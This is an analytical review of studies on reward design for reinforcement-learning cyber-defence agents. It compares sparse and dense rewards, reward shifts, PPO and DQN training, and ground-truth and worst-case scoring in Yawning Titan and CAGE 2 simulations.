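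SP works better than SN partly because a mistake affects the return sooner. Under SP, one missed intrusion interrupts the rewards for about ten steps, so the return falls well below the prediction and PPO corrects the policy. A competent agent under SN can miss many intrusions before its return changes at all. The frequency of the reward doesn't fully explain SP's advantage, because a well-trained SP agent receives +1 at every step, and a constant reward contains no more information than a constant 0.

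In MiniCAGE, SN penalises only Impact on the operational server, so a defender that prevents every Impact gets the highest possible return even if the attacker controls every enterprise server.

The combined reward, SPN, uses both the +1 and the −1. Early in training, when the attacker often takes the whole network, the agent learns from the −1 to keep part of the network. Once it can keep the whole network clean, it learns from smaller lapses because it misses the +1 when they happen. SPN should help most where a clean network is hard to achieve at first.

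### When the defender moves first without decoys

In one version of Yawning Titan, SP does worse than DN. The defender moves first and can only scan or restore, so it can clean up after the previous step's attack but can't prevent the next one. Bates and colleagues explain that the network then ends a step clean only if the attacker is idle, which happens 10% of the time. A perfect defender can expect about ten rewards in a 100-step episode, compared with 100 in the standard order. SP agents averaged 5.6.

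The table below shows the ground truth score for each network, averaged over 25 training runs. The score is the number of compromised nodes during a step or at its end, whichever is larger, so lower is better.

| Nodes | SP, no decoys | DN, no decoys | SP, with decoys | DN, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
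| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

Without decoys, SP is ahead in the two smallest networks and behind in the other three. Network size may matter because of the attacker's pace. A defender that is m nodes behind needs m idle steps to get the network clean, which takes about 10m steps in total. In a network of two nodes, the defender is never more than about 20 steps from its next reward. In a network of 50, a defender that falls ten nodes behind will probably get no reward for the rest of the episode, however well it plays. DN gives the defender credit for each node it clears, so a defender trained on DN can learn that holding the attacker to 20 nodes is better than losing 30.

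The same arithmetic applies in the standard order, yet SP agents reached the best possible score there at every network size. The two orders differ in how clearly the reward marks a good action at the start of an episode. In the standard order, the right restore raises the chance of a +1 in that step from 10% to 100%. When the defender moves first, its opening action does not affect the first reward. If the attacker then takes a node, restoring it raises the chance of a +1 from 0% to 10%, so nine times out of ten a correct restore gets the same reward as a useless one.

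SP still ranks the policies correctly in this setting. With 50 nodes and no decoys, 2 of the 25 SP runs found the best possible policy, with an average of 0.90 compromised nodes. None of the DN runs found it, although they did better on average. The difficulty is finding that policy, which a better learner can sometimes do. When Bates and colleagues separated PPO's policy and value networks and retuned its settings, all 25 SP runs in the ten-node network reached 0.90, up from 10 runs before. They tested this only with ten nodes, so it is unknown whether it would help in larger networks.

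Adding a penalty for total compromise also helped. With ten nodes and the original version of PPO, all 25 SPN runs found the best policy. Averages elsewhere in the paper imply that SPN scored about 1.43 with 50 nodes. The printed score is 14.31, which would be worse than SP, but it can't be reconciled with those averages and probably has a misplaced decimal point. If so, SPN largely avoids the failure.

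Decoys remove the problem because they let the defender prevent an attack and end any step with a clean network. With decoys, SP agents had no compromised nodes in networks of up to 20 nodes. With 50 nodes, 23 of the 25 runs also had none, and the other two must have averaged about 17 compromised nodes each to produce the overall average of 1.36. Failures became rare, but a designer who trained only one agent could still have ended up with one that failed.

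### Goal alignment and frequent encounter

Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward works if it is goal-aligned and the agent can encounter it often during training. A reward is goal-aligned when it is highest exactly when the designer's goal is met. SN in Yawning Titan is not goal-aligned, because an agent can get the highest return while losing nearly every node. SP is goal-aligned if the goal is a clean network, but in large networks without decoys, a defender that moves first encounters the reward too rarely.

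Whether a reward is aligned depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants a clean network that people can also use, SP is only partly aligned, because the agent that restores the entry node at every step keeps the network clean but doesn't account for whether people can use it.

The agent needs to reach the goal often, which limits how far the results extend. Bates and colleagues say sparse rewards work well here partly because "each episode begins in (or near) the goal state of an uncompromised network". They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general. Their agents have to keep the network uncompromised, whereas in many other tasks the agent starts far from the goal and may never reach it by chance.

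### Why designers turned to dense rewards

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to stack a smaller block on a larger one. The arm received a reward of 1 while the smaller block was touching another object but not the robot or the ground, and 0 otherwise. To get any reward, it had to grasp the block, lift it, place it and let go. DDPG, a standard algorithm, learned nothing even with 36 simulated arms collecting experience at once, because random movements almost never stack a block.

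*What, not how* (2020), a paper on a robotic insertion task, describes the same trade-off, in which sparse rewards are easy to define and avoid biasing the agent but give it no useful feedback until it completes the task. The usual remedy is a dense reward that rises as the arm approaches the block and lifts it, so the arm can improve before its first success. Designers have therefore thought dense rewards necessary for exploration, and the case for them is strong when success takes a long chain of correct actions.

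The drawback is that the designer has to know in advance what progress looks like. Riedmiller and colleagues argue that hand-designed guidance inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find. They kept the stacking reward sparse and gave the robot simple side tasks, such as touching or moving a block, each with its own sparse reward and policy. A scheduler switched between these policies during an episode, so the arm was often already holding or moving a block when it attempted to stack. The agent learned to stack in all five training runs, after about 5,000 episodes per simulated arm. So the main reward can stay sparse if something else brings the agent to the goal often enough. More recently, *DISCOVER* (2025) builds automated curricula for sparse-reward tasks.

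### A test with robot arms

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents could learn such tasks from a simple reward alone. This work came before the experiments on cyber defence and has nothing to do with networks, so it is a useful outside check on the two conditions. The main task was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm quickly to a random target and keep it there. They compared three ways of setting the task:

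- With a guiding reward, the agent received +1 in the target and otherwise a penalty equal to its distance from the target.
- With a contact reward, it received +1 in the target and 0 elsewhere.
- With a minimum-time reward, it received −1 at every step until it reached the target and had almost stopped moving, which ended the episode.

The researchers trained 30 agents on each version with the same algorithm and settings, for both a large and a small target. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the minimum-time reward learned most slowly, and their progress varied more between runs. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the large target about three times as fast as the others and the small one about twice as fast, and they stayed in the target longer. They also scored as well on the guiding reward as the agents trained on it when the target was large,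 and better when it was small.

This supports the idea that a simple, goal-aligned reward can produce a better final policy than a guiding one, though learning is slower. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) had already cited evidence that sparse rewards with a suitable algorithm can beat poorly shaped dense ones. The support for SP in particular is weaker, because SP most resembles the contact reward, and the contact agents did at best slightly better than the guiding-reward agents. The minimum-time reward is nonzero at every step before the goal, so it is sparse only in the sense that it makes few distinctions. Its episodes also had a different ending condition, which required agents to come almost to a stop in the target. The other agents often failed to do this, so practice at stopping may account for some of the minimum-time agents' advantage.

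Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, hit the target in 20,000 steps. They varied the time limit after which the arm was moved to a new starting position, and found that agents learned better with limits that produced more hits. Based on these simulations, they treated an average of ten hits as enough for learning to succeed.

Vasan and colleagues then applied this rule to four real robots that had to find a target by camera. On one robot arm, an untrained agent averaged 13 hits with a six-second limit but only 7.8 with a 30-second limit, because a longer limit leaves more time to be stuck in an unhelpful position. With suitable limits, the four robots averaged 11 to 19 hits, and all learned their tasks in about one to four and a half hours of robot time. On the two arms where the researchers compared the final policies with those trained on a guiding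 reward, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster. Every robot could reach the threshold of ten hits with some time limit, so these trials provide little evidence about tasks that fall below it.

For a sparse reward to teach an agent when to restore, the agent has to receive it often, and its actions have to affect whether it arrives. The rule leaves out the second condition, as a rough count for Yawning Titan shows. Even a completely passive defender is rewarded for a clean network at the end of each step before the first attack. This averages one step in every nine episodes, or about 22 rewards in 20,000 steps (200 episodes). That is twice the robotics threshold, regardless of network size or order of play, yet SP agents that moved first usually failed with 50 nodes and no decoys. The threshold may not carry over exactly because the algorithms and tasks differ. A more basic difference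 is that a robot hits its target because of how it moved, while the passive defender gets all 22 rewards because the attacker has not yet attacked. Those rewards therefore contain no information about which action was right.

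## Why the sign, size and offset of a reward matter

SP's rewards are sparse and positive, while DN's are dense and negative. When SP trains a better defender than DN, either difference could be the reason. Separating their effects requires theory about what rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it does. It also requires experiments, because an agent may fail to learn a policy that is optimal in theory.

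### When the best policy stays the same

Suppose a designer replaces every reward r with kr + b, where k is a positive number and b is any constant. Over an episode of T steps, a policy that had return G now has return

G′ = kG + b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = kG + b(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

If all episodes have the same length, the last term is the same for every policy. Multiplying by k changes the size of the gaps between returns but not their order, so the policy with the highest G also has the highest G′.

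*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) states the same result for rewards that continue forever, where adding a constant b to every reward adds b / (1 − γ) to every Q-value. With γ at 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the Q-values for restoring a host and for waiting both by 100, so the better choice stays the same.

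Rescaling the whole reward function also preserves the trade-offs it sets. If one restore is penalized as much as ten steps with a compromised user host, it still is after the designer doubles every number. Rescaling only some of the penalties changes these trade-offs. Adding a bonus for particular states or actions can change them too, except in special forms such as potential-based shaping.

### When an episode can end early

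The argument fails if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose a simulator ends the episode as soon as the attacker controls every node, which saves computing time. A defender in trouble has 50 steps left. If it fights on, it can end half of those steps with a clean network. If it does nothing, it loses the whole network after five steps. Ignoring discounting, the total rewards are:

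| Defender's choice | SP (+1 if clean, otherwise 0) | SP minus 1 (0 if clean, otherwise −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fight on for 50 steps | 25 | −25 |
| Give up and lose after 5 steps | 0 | −5 |

Under SP, the defender should keep defending. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, giving up becomes better, because losing the network ends the penalties. In general, adding b to every reward gives the longer of two episodes an extra b points for each additional step, so a negative b favors the shorter episode.

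The designer can avoid this by letting every episode run to its full length, or by applying the penalty for the missing steps when an episode ends early. In the example, a defender that gave up would lose another 45 points, for a total of −50. Fighting on would then be better by 25 points, as it was under SP.

A positive constant can cause the opposite problem, because an agent that earns a point every step has a reason to delay finishing its task. A constant reward per step is sometimes useful. Vasan and colleagues gave their robots a minimum-time reward of −1 per step until arrival, which teaches speed only because arriving stops the penalties. Adding 1 to it would make every reward 0, and the robots would have nothing to learn.

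Bates and colleagues fixed every episode at 100 steps in their 2026 experiments, so adding a constant to every reward could not change which policy was best. Any effect of the shift must have come from its influence on learning.

### Rescaled penalties in CAGE 2

Three years earlier, Bates and colleagues had tested how the size of penalties affects agents. They used the original CAGE 2 simulator with two bugs fixed, and based their agents on the competition winner, which learned with PPO and always chose the most effective decoy for a host. For each version of the reward, they trained 15 agents from scratch against the B-line attacker and 15 against Meander, for 75,000 episodes each. They then scored every agent on the default reward, whatever reward it had trained on. The table gives average scores for 100-step episodes, where higher (less negative) is better.

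| Training reward | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Penalties of 1 and 10 multiplied by 10, penalty of 0.1 unchanged | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| +0.1 in steps that would have given 0 | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| +1 in steps that would have given 0 | −15.8 | −17.2 |
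| Default plus curiosity bonus | −18.1 | −19.0 |

Dividing every penalty by ten can't change the best policy, so the agents trained this way, which scored −43.7 against Meander, failed to learn it. They also learned more slowly against B-line, though they caught up. Bates and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the weak signal from such small rewards.

The PPO formula they used suggests a more specific cause, which they did not test. It includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which keeps the agent exploring. Dividing the rewards by ten also divides the part of the formula that favours better actions by ten, but it does not change the bonus. The bonus then has ten times as much relative weight and may outweigh small differences between actions. Some implementations rescale the rewards or the estimated advantages first, which would weaken this effect.

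The uneven change does alter what the agent should do. Bates and colleagues list the new penalties by size, so the penalty for a restore presumably rose from 1 to 10 along with the other 1-point penalties. One restore would then carry the same penalty as 100 steps with a compromised user host, instead of 10. In the one-host calculation with γ at 0.99, a ratio of 100 is too high for restoring to be worthwhile at any positive p. The only reason to restore a user host would be to stop the attacker moving further into the network.

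The two failures look similar, though their causes differ. With all penalties divided by ten, agents did only slightly worse than the default agents in 30-step episodes (−7.1 against −5.6). The scores for longer episodes imply that the agents with scaled-down penalties lost about 0.53 points per step after step 50, compared with 0.52 for the uneven change and 0.16 for the default agents. An attacker that holds most of the user subnet, at 0.1 points per host, would cause losses of about that size, but so would one that holds an enterprise server about half the time. Both changes make the user-host penalty small compared with something else in training, and Meander, unlike B-line, works through the whole user subnet. That could explain why the changes hurt only the agents facing Meander, but Bates and colleagues did not report which hosts those agents lost.

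### Positive rewards and curiosity

Two of the 2023 reward functions gave the agent +0.1 or +1 in any step that would otherwise have earned 0. Bates and colleagues wanted to see whether a positive reward for a healthy network would help an agent that had only received penalties.

These bonuses aren't constant shifts, because they apply only to some steps. They also shrink the penalty for a restore relative to the penalty for a compromised host. Without a bonus, one restore is as bad as ten steps with one compromised user host. With the +1 bonus, a step with one compromised user host is 1.1 points worse than a clean step, and a step spent on a restore is 2 points worse, so one restore is as bad as 1.8 steps of compromise. With the +0.1 bonus, one restore is as bad as 5.5 steps.

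Even so, the small improvements in score against B-line were not statistically significant, and neither bonus helped against Meander. Scores on the default reward may not reflect a change in behaviour, because an agent that restored user hosts more often would lose points for the extra restores but lose fewer for compromised hosts. Bates and colleagues concluded that the agents had not learned to exploit the bonus, for example by avoiding scans of machines that might be compromised.

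The last variant added a curiosity bonus. A neural network predicts what the agent will observe after its next action, and the agent gets a larger reward when the prediction is wrong, which draws it towards unfamiliar situations. The bonus made scores worse on average against both attackers, and more variable. A single agent trained with a bonus 100 times as large did no better.

Earlier entrants in the CAGE competitions had reported large gains from curiosity. Bates and colleagues suggest that choosing decoys automatically had since removed much of the need to explore, and that some of the earlier gains may have come from strategies that exploited bugs. The baseline scores are also a reason for some caution about the simulator. The winning agent had scored −13.8 against B-line in the competition version and −16.0 after retraining in the corrected one. Fixing two bugs therefore changed the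 score against B-line more than any of the reward changes did.

In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues call the 2023 results "inconclusive", noting that the earlier study judged policies only by episodic reward and used one algorithm and one order of play. The results are still a useful warning. A change that is harmless in theory more than doubled the losses against one attacker but made no difference against B-line, so testing against B-line alone would have missed the problem.

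### Reversing the signs

In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues directly tested the effect of a reward's sign in Yawning Titan, using the two shifted rewards introduced earlier (SP minus 1 and DN plus 10 in a ten-node network). They trained 25 PPO agents for each reward in each setting.

One setting used a random order of play. Chance decided whether the attacker or the defender moved first, and the two then took turns moving first, so the attacker could strike twice before the defender acted. The table shows the ground truth scores, where lower is better.

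| Order and actions | SP | SP minus 1 | DN | DN plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first, no decoys | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| Attacker first, with decoys | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Defender first, no decoys | 3.91 | 2.61 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| Defender first, with decoys | 0 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.15 |
| Random, no decoys | 1.35 | 1.35 | 6.85 | 6.43 |
| Random, with decoys | 0.99 | 1.22 | 6.33 | 6.80 |

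SP's success did not depend on its rewards being positive. Even with negative rewards, it did much better than DN with positive ones. In the random order, both versions of SP left about one node compromised, while both versions of DN left more than six. The shifted SP did slightly worse than SPN with decoys (1.22 against 1.04), although one passage in the paper reports the opposite.

The sign still had some effect on learning. When the defender moved first without decoys, 20 of the 25 agents trained on the shifted SP found the best policy, compared with 10 for ordinary SP. With decoys and the same move order, 15 agents trained on the positive version of DN found it, compared with 4 for ordinary DN. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but SP improved when its rewards became negative, while DN improved when its rewards became positive.

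### How large value errors crowd out policy learning

Bates and colleagues then tried five versions of SP, which gave a reward of 1 − c when the network was clean and −c otherwise. They initially found that c strongly affected performance, and traced this to the way PPO updates its neural networks.

Each update follows a gradient, the set of changes to a network's weights that would reduce its error fastest. PPO has one gradient for the policy and another for the value function. If their combined size exceeds a cap, the standard implementation shrinks both by the same factor to prevent destructively large updates. This cap is separate from PPO's limit on changes to action probabilities. When the value function's predictions are badly wrong, its gradient is large, so the cap shrinks both gradients sharply and the policy changes very little.

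A constant shift in the reward can make a new value network's predictions badly wrong, because its outputs start near zero. If the defended network stays compromised, the agent receives −c at every step, and the correct value approaches −c / (1 − γ), which is −150 at γ = 0.99 and c = 1.5. Under ordinary SP, the correct value is 0, so the initial prediction for this worst state is already close.

To remove the problem, Bates and colleagues gave the policy and value networks separate caps. They used the modified PPO mentioned earlier, which keeps the two networks separate and has retuned hyperparameters. The table shows the ratio of the value gradient's size to the policy gradient's, averaged over the last fifth of training, and the ground truth scores from the hardest setting.

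| Shift c | Reward if clean / otherwise | Value gradient ÷ policy gradient | Score, random order with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.5 / +0.5 | 7.7 | 2.02 |
| 0 (ordinary SP) | +1 / 0 | 4.3 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 5.7 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0 / −1 | 9.7 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 / −1.5 | 14.4 | 4.98 |

As a rough illustration, suppose that the two gradients count equally towards a shared cap and affect separate weights. The policy's part of a capped update is then about 23% of the cap at a ratio of 4.3, and about 7% at a ratio of 14.4.

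With the modified PPO, the shift had little effect in the other five settings, where the five versions' average scores were within half a node of each other. Only c = 1.5 stands out in the table, and ordinary SP isn't the best version there. Bates and colleagues nevertheless suggest that SP may be uniquely preferable because its gradient ratio is the lowest. A low ratio is a plausible reason to expect easier learning, but SP's final scores aren't consistently better than those of moderately shifted versions.

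The explanation has some gaps. Bates and colleagues changed the networks, the caps and other settings together, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the caps. Ordinary SP also did worse with the modified algorithm in the random order with decoys, scoring 2.69 instead of 0.99. A shift of c = 1 gives the same reward as SP minus 1. With the original PPO, agents trained on that reward learned about as well as those trained on SP, or better, in five of the six settings. The shared cap may therefore seriously harm learning only at some shifts or under some training settings.

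### Shifted rewards in value-based learning

Adding a constant to the reward affects learning in another way when the agent chooses actions by their estimated values, as a DQN does. Sun and colleagues show that this shift is equivalent to starting the Q-network from different initial estimates.

Suppose a DQN's estimates all start near zero. Under SP, every true value is zero or higher. The first action that earns +1 soon looks better than the actions the agent hasn't tried, so the agent tends to repeat it. Under SP minus 1, every true value is zero or lower. An action the agent has tried often will have a negative estimate, while an untried action's estimate is still near zero, the value of a perfect defence, so the agent tends to choose the untried action. Shifting rewards down therefore encourages exploration, while shifting them up encourages the agent to repeat actions that have already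 earned reward. This depends on the network leaving its estimates for unfamiliar actions near zero, which Sun and colleagues regard as a mild assumption.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. On five exploration tasks, including several small mazes, subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped a DQN learn. In tests that combined a shift with a curiosity bonus, downward shifts of 1 to 2.5 points worked well, while much larger ones caused so much exploration that learning slowed. When agents could learn only from a fixed set of recorded data, upward shifts helped instead.

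The maze results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the proof assumes that rewards continue forever. If an episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, a penalty on every step also increases the benefit of getting there sooner. Some of the gain could come from that added incentive rather than from the initial estimates.

Sun and colleagues also compared the two versions of a goal reward that Bates and colleagues later tested. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, agents normally received 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Changing this to +1 and 0 slowed learning drastically, although the comparison used only four runs per version. In Yawning Titan, the same change made little difference in most settings, probably because the cyber defender starts at its goal, whereas the robot has to find its own. Subtracting 1 clearly helped SP in only one setting, where ordinary SP agents had the most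 trouble finding the best policy.

The studies also used different algorithms. Bates and colleagues suggest that SP is more robust to the choice of algorithm than its shifted versions, but they ran their shift experiments only with PPO, so they have no direct evidence for this. The results from Sun and colleagues give designers who use DQN a reason to try rewards of 0 and −1 as well as +1 and 0.

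A curiosity bonus that is always positive also acts partly as an upward shift in reward. Sun and colleagues found that one such bonus made a DQN explore less effectively than no bonus did. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, it helped instead. The curiosity bonus in the 2023 CAGE 2 experiments was also positive, but those agents used PPO, so it is unclear whether the same correction would have helped them.

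### Sign, sparsity and size

The ablations rule out positive sign as the main reason SP outperforms DN. Similarly, adding 1 to SN in Yawning Titan would make every reward zero or positive without aligning the reward any better with the goal.

Bates and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from sparse structure. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this because the rewards in SP and DN also differ in size. In a ten-node network, SP's rewards span one point per step, while DN's span ten. Adding 10 to DN's rewards changes their sign, but they still span ten points. The value function must therefore learn a much wider range of values under either version of DN, and with a shared cap, its errors could hold back the policy more than under SP.

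Bates and colleagues did not report results for a dense reward trained with the modified PPO, or for one divided by the number of nodes. Dividing DN by ten would give it the same range as SP without changing the distinctions it makes or the trade-offs it implies. If the gap to SP remained, size could not be the cause. The DQN results suggest that some of the gap would remain, since sparse rewards also did better on average there and DQN has no separate policy update for value errors to crowd out. But size can affect a DQN's learning in other ways, so those results don't show how much of SP's advantage comes from sparsity alone.

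## How well each reward protects the network

An agent's return can't show which reward function protects a network best, because each function awards points on its own scale. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, agents trained on SP averaged 100 points per episode in Yawning Titan, while agents trained on DN averaged −493. SP never gives a negative reward and DN never gives a positive one, so the SP agents would have had the higher return even if they had defended the network worse.

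Scoring every agent on a single reward function removes the difference in scale, but it favours agents that trained on that function. Cyber gyms also usually calculate the reward from the state of the network at the end of a step, which hides any intrusion that the defender clears within the step. For example, an agent that lets the attacker take a node in every step and restores it before the step ends earns 100 points under SP, the same as an agent that blocks every attack with a decoy.

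### The ground truth score

To compare agents fairly, Bates and colleagues introduced a ground truth score in their 2025 workshop paper. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, the preprint of the 2026 paper discussed above, define it for a time step t as

score(t) = max(mᵢₙₜᵣₐ, mₑₙ𝒹)

Here mᵢₙₜᵣₐ is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step, after one side has moved, and mₑₙ𝒹 is the number after both have moved. In their example, three nodes are compromised mid-step, the defender clears one, and two remain compromised at the end, which gives a score of 3 for that step. An agent's overall score is its average over all steps, and lower is better. The 2025 paper printed the same scores with a minus sign.

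The score doesn't depend on the training reward, but it still reflects a judgement about what matters, because it counts every host equally and leaves out disruption. Equal weights are reasonable in Yawning Titan, where no node is worth more than another. In CAGE 2, however, they make an intruder on one office computer count as much as an intruder on the operational server.

The score isn't biased towards sparse rewards, since DN is the closest to it of the five reward functions. When the defender moves first, the attacker moves last in each step and can only add compromised nodes, so the larger count is always the one at the end of the step. DN subtracts that number of points. If an SP agent scores better than a DN agent in this order, it would also have earned more reward under DN, so training on DN failed to find a policy that DN rewards more.

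This also allows a check on the published figures. With decoys and the defender moving first, DN agents lost an average of 533 points per 100-step episode, or 5.3 compromised nodes per step. Their ground truth score in the same setting should be equal, but it is 3.0. The returns probably come from different episodes, perhaps from training, when PPO still picks some actions at random. Such a mismatch may partly explain the poor correlation between returns and scores that Bates and colleagues cite as a reason to use the new measure.

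### Three orders of play

A simulator has to decide who acts first in each time step, although real attackers and defenders don't take turns. Bates and colleagues trained and tested agents in the three orders described earlier: attacker first (the standard in both Yawning Titan and CAGE 2), defender first, and the random order, in which the two sides alternate in moving first.

The order of moves limits how well any defender can protect the network. The best possible score is 0.90 in both fixed orders, unless the defender moves first and has decoys, in which case it is 0.

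Bates and colleagues give no best score for the random order, but without decoys it is possible to calculate the score of a defender that always clears a node when there is one to clear. Alternating who moves first gives each side two moves in a row. After the defender's two moves, the network is clean. The attacker then takes an average of 0.9 nodes with the last move of that step and another 0.9 with the first move of the next, so the two steps have average scores of 0.9 and 1.8. The overall average is 1.35, the same as SP agents achieved in the ten-node network without decoys.

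When the attacker and defender move in random order, decoys make the task harder to learn, though they allow better scores. A decoy is the right choice if the defender moves first, and a restore is right if the attacker does. The agent can see which nodes are compromised, but it cannot directly observe who will move first.

### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

The workshop paper used only PPO and the two fixed orders. The 2026 study added more reward functions, MiniCAGE, the random order, DQN and a measure of how badly agents do in their worst episodes.

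Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random starting points for each combination of reward, network size, order and action set, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. In Yawning Titan, they trained 3,750 agents with PPO alone. Training lasted from half a million steps on two-node networks to 2.5 million on 50-node networks. The experiments behind the published results took 720 processor days.

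Averaging the 2025 scores for SP, SN and DN gives the 2026 averages for the fixed orders to two decimal places, so the later paper almost certainly includes the same runs. Its new settings extend the earlier result, but its results in the old settings are not an independent replication.

### Average protection in Yawning Titan

The table shows ground truth scores averaged over the five network sizes and three orders of play. The 95% confidence intervals are for PPO with decoys.

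| Training reward | PPO, with decoys | 95% interval | PPO, no decoys | DQN, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 | 1.97 | 1.12 |
| SP | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 | 4.58 | 1.48 |
| CDN | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 | 6.03 | 5.44 |
| DN | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 | 5.84 | 3.80 |
| SN | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 | 9.92 | 5.98 |

With decoys, PPO agents trained on SP or SPN had fewer than half as many compromised nodes as those trained on either dense reward, and the intervals are far apart. The intervals for SP and SPN overlap, so these averages don't establish which is better. DN and CDN are nearly equal, which suggests that CDN's mild action penalties had little effect on protection. Without decoys, SP's lead over DN is much smaller, partly because SP has trouble in large networks when the defender moves first.

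SN is worst in every column, as its fading signal would suggest.

The breakdown by network size gives CDN a score of 8.73 with five nodes, which must be an error because only five nodes can be compromised. The overall average of 6.21 implies that the correct score is about 1.65. CDN's averages by order of play include the same error, so they are also too high.

The overall averages also depend heavily on one setting, the 50-node network with random order, where agents trained on SP and SPN both did badly. For SP, this setting accounts for two thirds of the total across all fifteen settings. Without it, the average with decoys falls to 0.96 for SP and 0.86 for SPN, compared with 4.42 for DN. In most settings, agents trained on SP and SPN held the attacker to less than one node.

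### Network size and random order

The next table separates the effects of network size and order of play for PPO agents with decoys. The random-order scores for 2, 5 and 20 nodes come from subtracting the fixed-order scores from the published averages, because Bates and colleagues did not report them separately.

| Nodes | SP, attacker first | DN, attacker first | SP, random | DN, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
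| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.99 | 6.33 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 4.29 | 4.71 | 16.98 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 12.53 | 26.98 | 32.39 |

When the attacker moves first, network size does not affect how well SP performs. Even with 50 nodes, all 25 SP runs and all 25 SPN runs found the best possible policy. None of the DN, CDN or SN runs did, and the best DN run scored 1.89. A designer who trained only one agent on SP in this setting could expect it to perform as well as any other.

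In the random order, SP agents did well with up to ten nodes, worse with 20, and mostly failed with 50. Their lead over DN is largest in the 20-node network, at about 12 nodes, and shrinks to about five in the 50-node network. So the claim in Bates and colleagues' conference summary that the advantage of simple sparse rewards grows with the size of the environment holds for the standard order, but only up to 20 nodes in the random order.

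SP's average of 26.98 with 50 nodes combines two very different outcomes. Its best run scored 0.94, so SP can produce an excellent defender at this size, but few runs came close. If the failed runs scored about the same as the average DN run, roughly 4 of the 25 SP runs succeeded. The same estimate gives about 11 successful runs for SPN, which averaged 18.04 and also had a best run of 0.94. No DN run scored better than 27.67.

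SPN was more dependable than SP in the harder random-order settings. With 20 nodes, the published averages imply that SPN scored no more than about 1.2, compared with 4.71 for SP. With 50 nodes and no decoys, SPN averaged 13.57, and its best run scored 1.34, about as good as the 1.35 calculated above. SP averaged 30.86 in the same setting, slightly worse than DN's 29.40, and even its best run had 25 nodes compromised on average.

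In the small networks, SPN's extra penalty gave no such benefit. With decoys, SP averaged better than SPN at 2, 5 and 10 nodes, and SPN's score of 0.92 at two nodes was also slightly worse than CDN's 0.85. With so few nodes, even a reasonable defender sometimes loses the whole network, so the −1 may distract the agent from preventing intrusions. Bates and colleagues did not test that explanation.

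### What changed with DQN

Bates and colleagues repeated the decoy experiments with DQN. Under the random order, DQN agents trained on SP averaged 1.42 across the five network sizes, while PPO agents averaged 6.91. For SPN, the averages were 1.23 with DQN and 4.50 with PPO. Most of the sharp decline under random order was therefore due to PPO failing to learn from the reward, at least at the settings used. DN did not improve to the same extent with DQN and still averaged 9.30.

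The result reversed when the defender moved first. DQN agents trained on DN did best, averaging 0.77, compared with 1.25 for SPN and 2.12 for SP. The other dense reward, CDN, scored 6.81, worse than all three. The estimates are uncertain enough that DN's lead over SP could be due to chance.

Even so, this contradicts the paper's statement that SP or SPN produces the best agents in every Yawning Titan configuration, with either algorithm. DN and CDN also lead slightly with DQN in two-node networks, averaging 0.69 against 0.71 for SP. The broader claim that sparse, goal-aligned rewards do better on average holds for both algorithms.

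### Performance in the worst episodes

An agent with a good average can still have occasional disastrous episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, describes these by averaging only the worst cases. For a score X where higher is worse, the version at 5% is

CVaR = E[X | X ≥ x₉₅]

where x₉₅ is the score that marks the start of the worst 5% of episodes.

Suppose an agent scores 1 in 95 of 100 episodes and 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 in the other five. Its average is 1.15, but its CVaR, the average of those five, is 4. A second agent that scores 1.3 in every episode has a worse average but a much better CVaR. The choice between them depends on how much an occasional bad episode matters.

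In Yawning Titan, the rewards rank in the same order by tail risk as by average score. For PPO with decoys, the average score in the worst 5% of episodes was 2.16 for SPN, 2.87 for SP, 6.52 for CDN, 6.60 for DN and 10.90 for SN. These scores are all within about 8% of the averages over all episodes because the episodes were nearly alike, so they add little information about safety.

Little can vary between episodes once training is over. Against a fixed policy in the standard order, only the timing of the red agent's idle steps is random. The red agent makes about 90 attacks in 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 3. In the 5% of episodes with the most attacks, a perfect defender faces about 96, which gives a score of 0.96. The published tail risk for SP in this order is also 0.96, so it reflects random variation in the number of attacks rather than a weakness in the defence.

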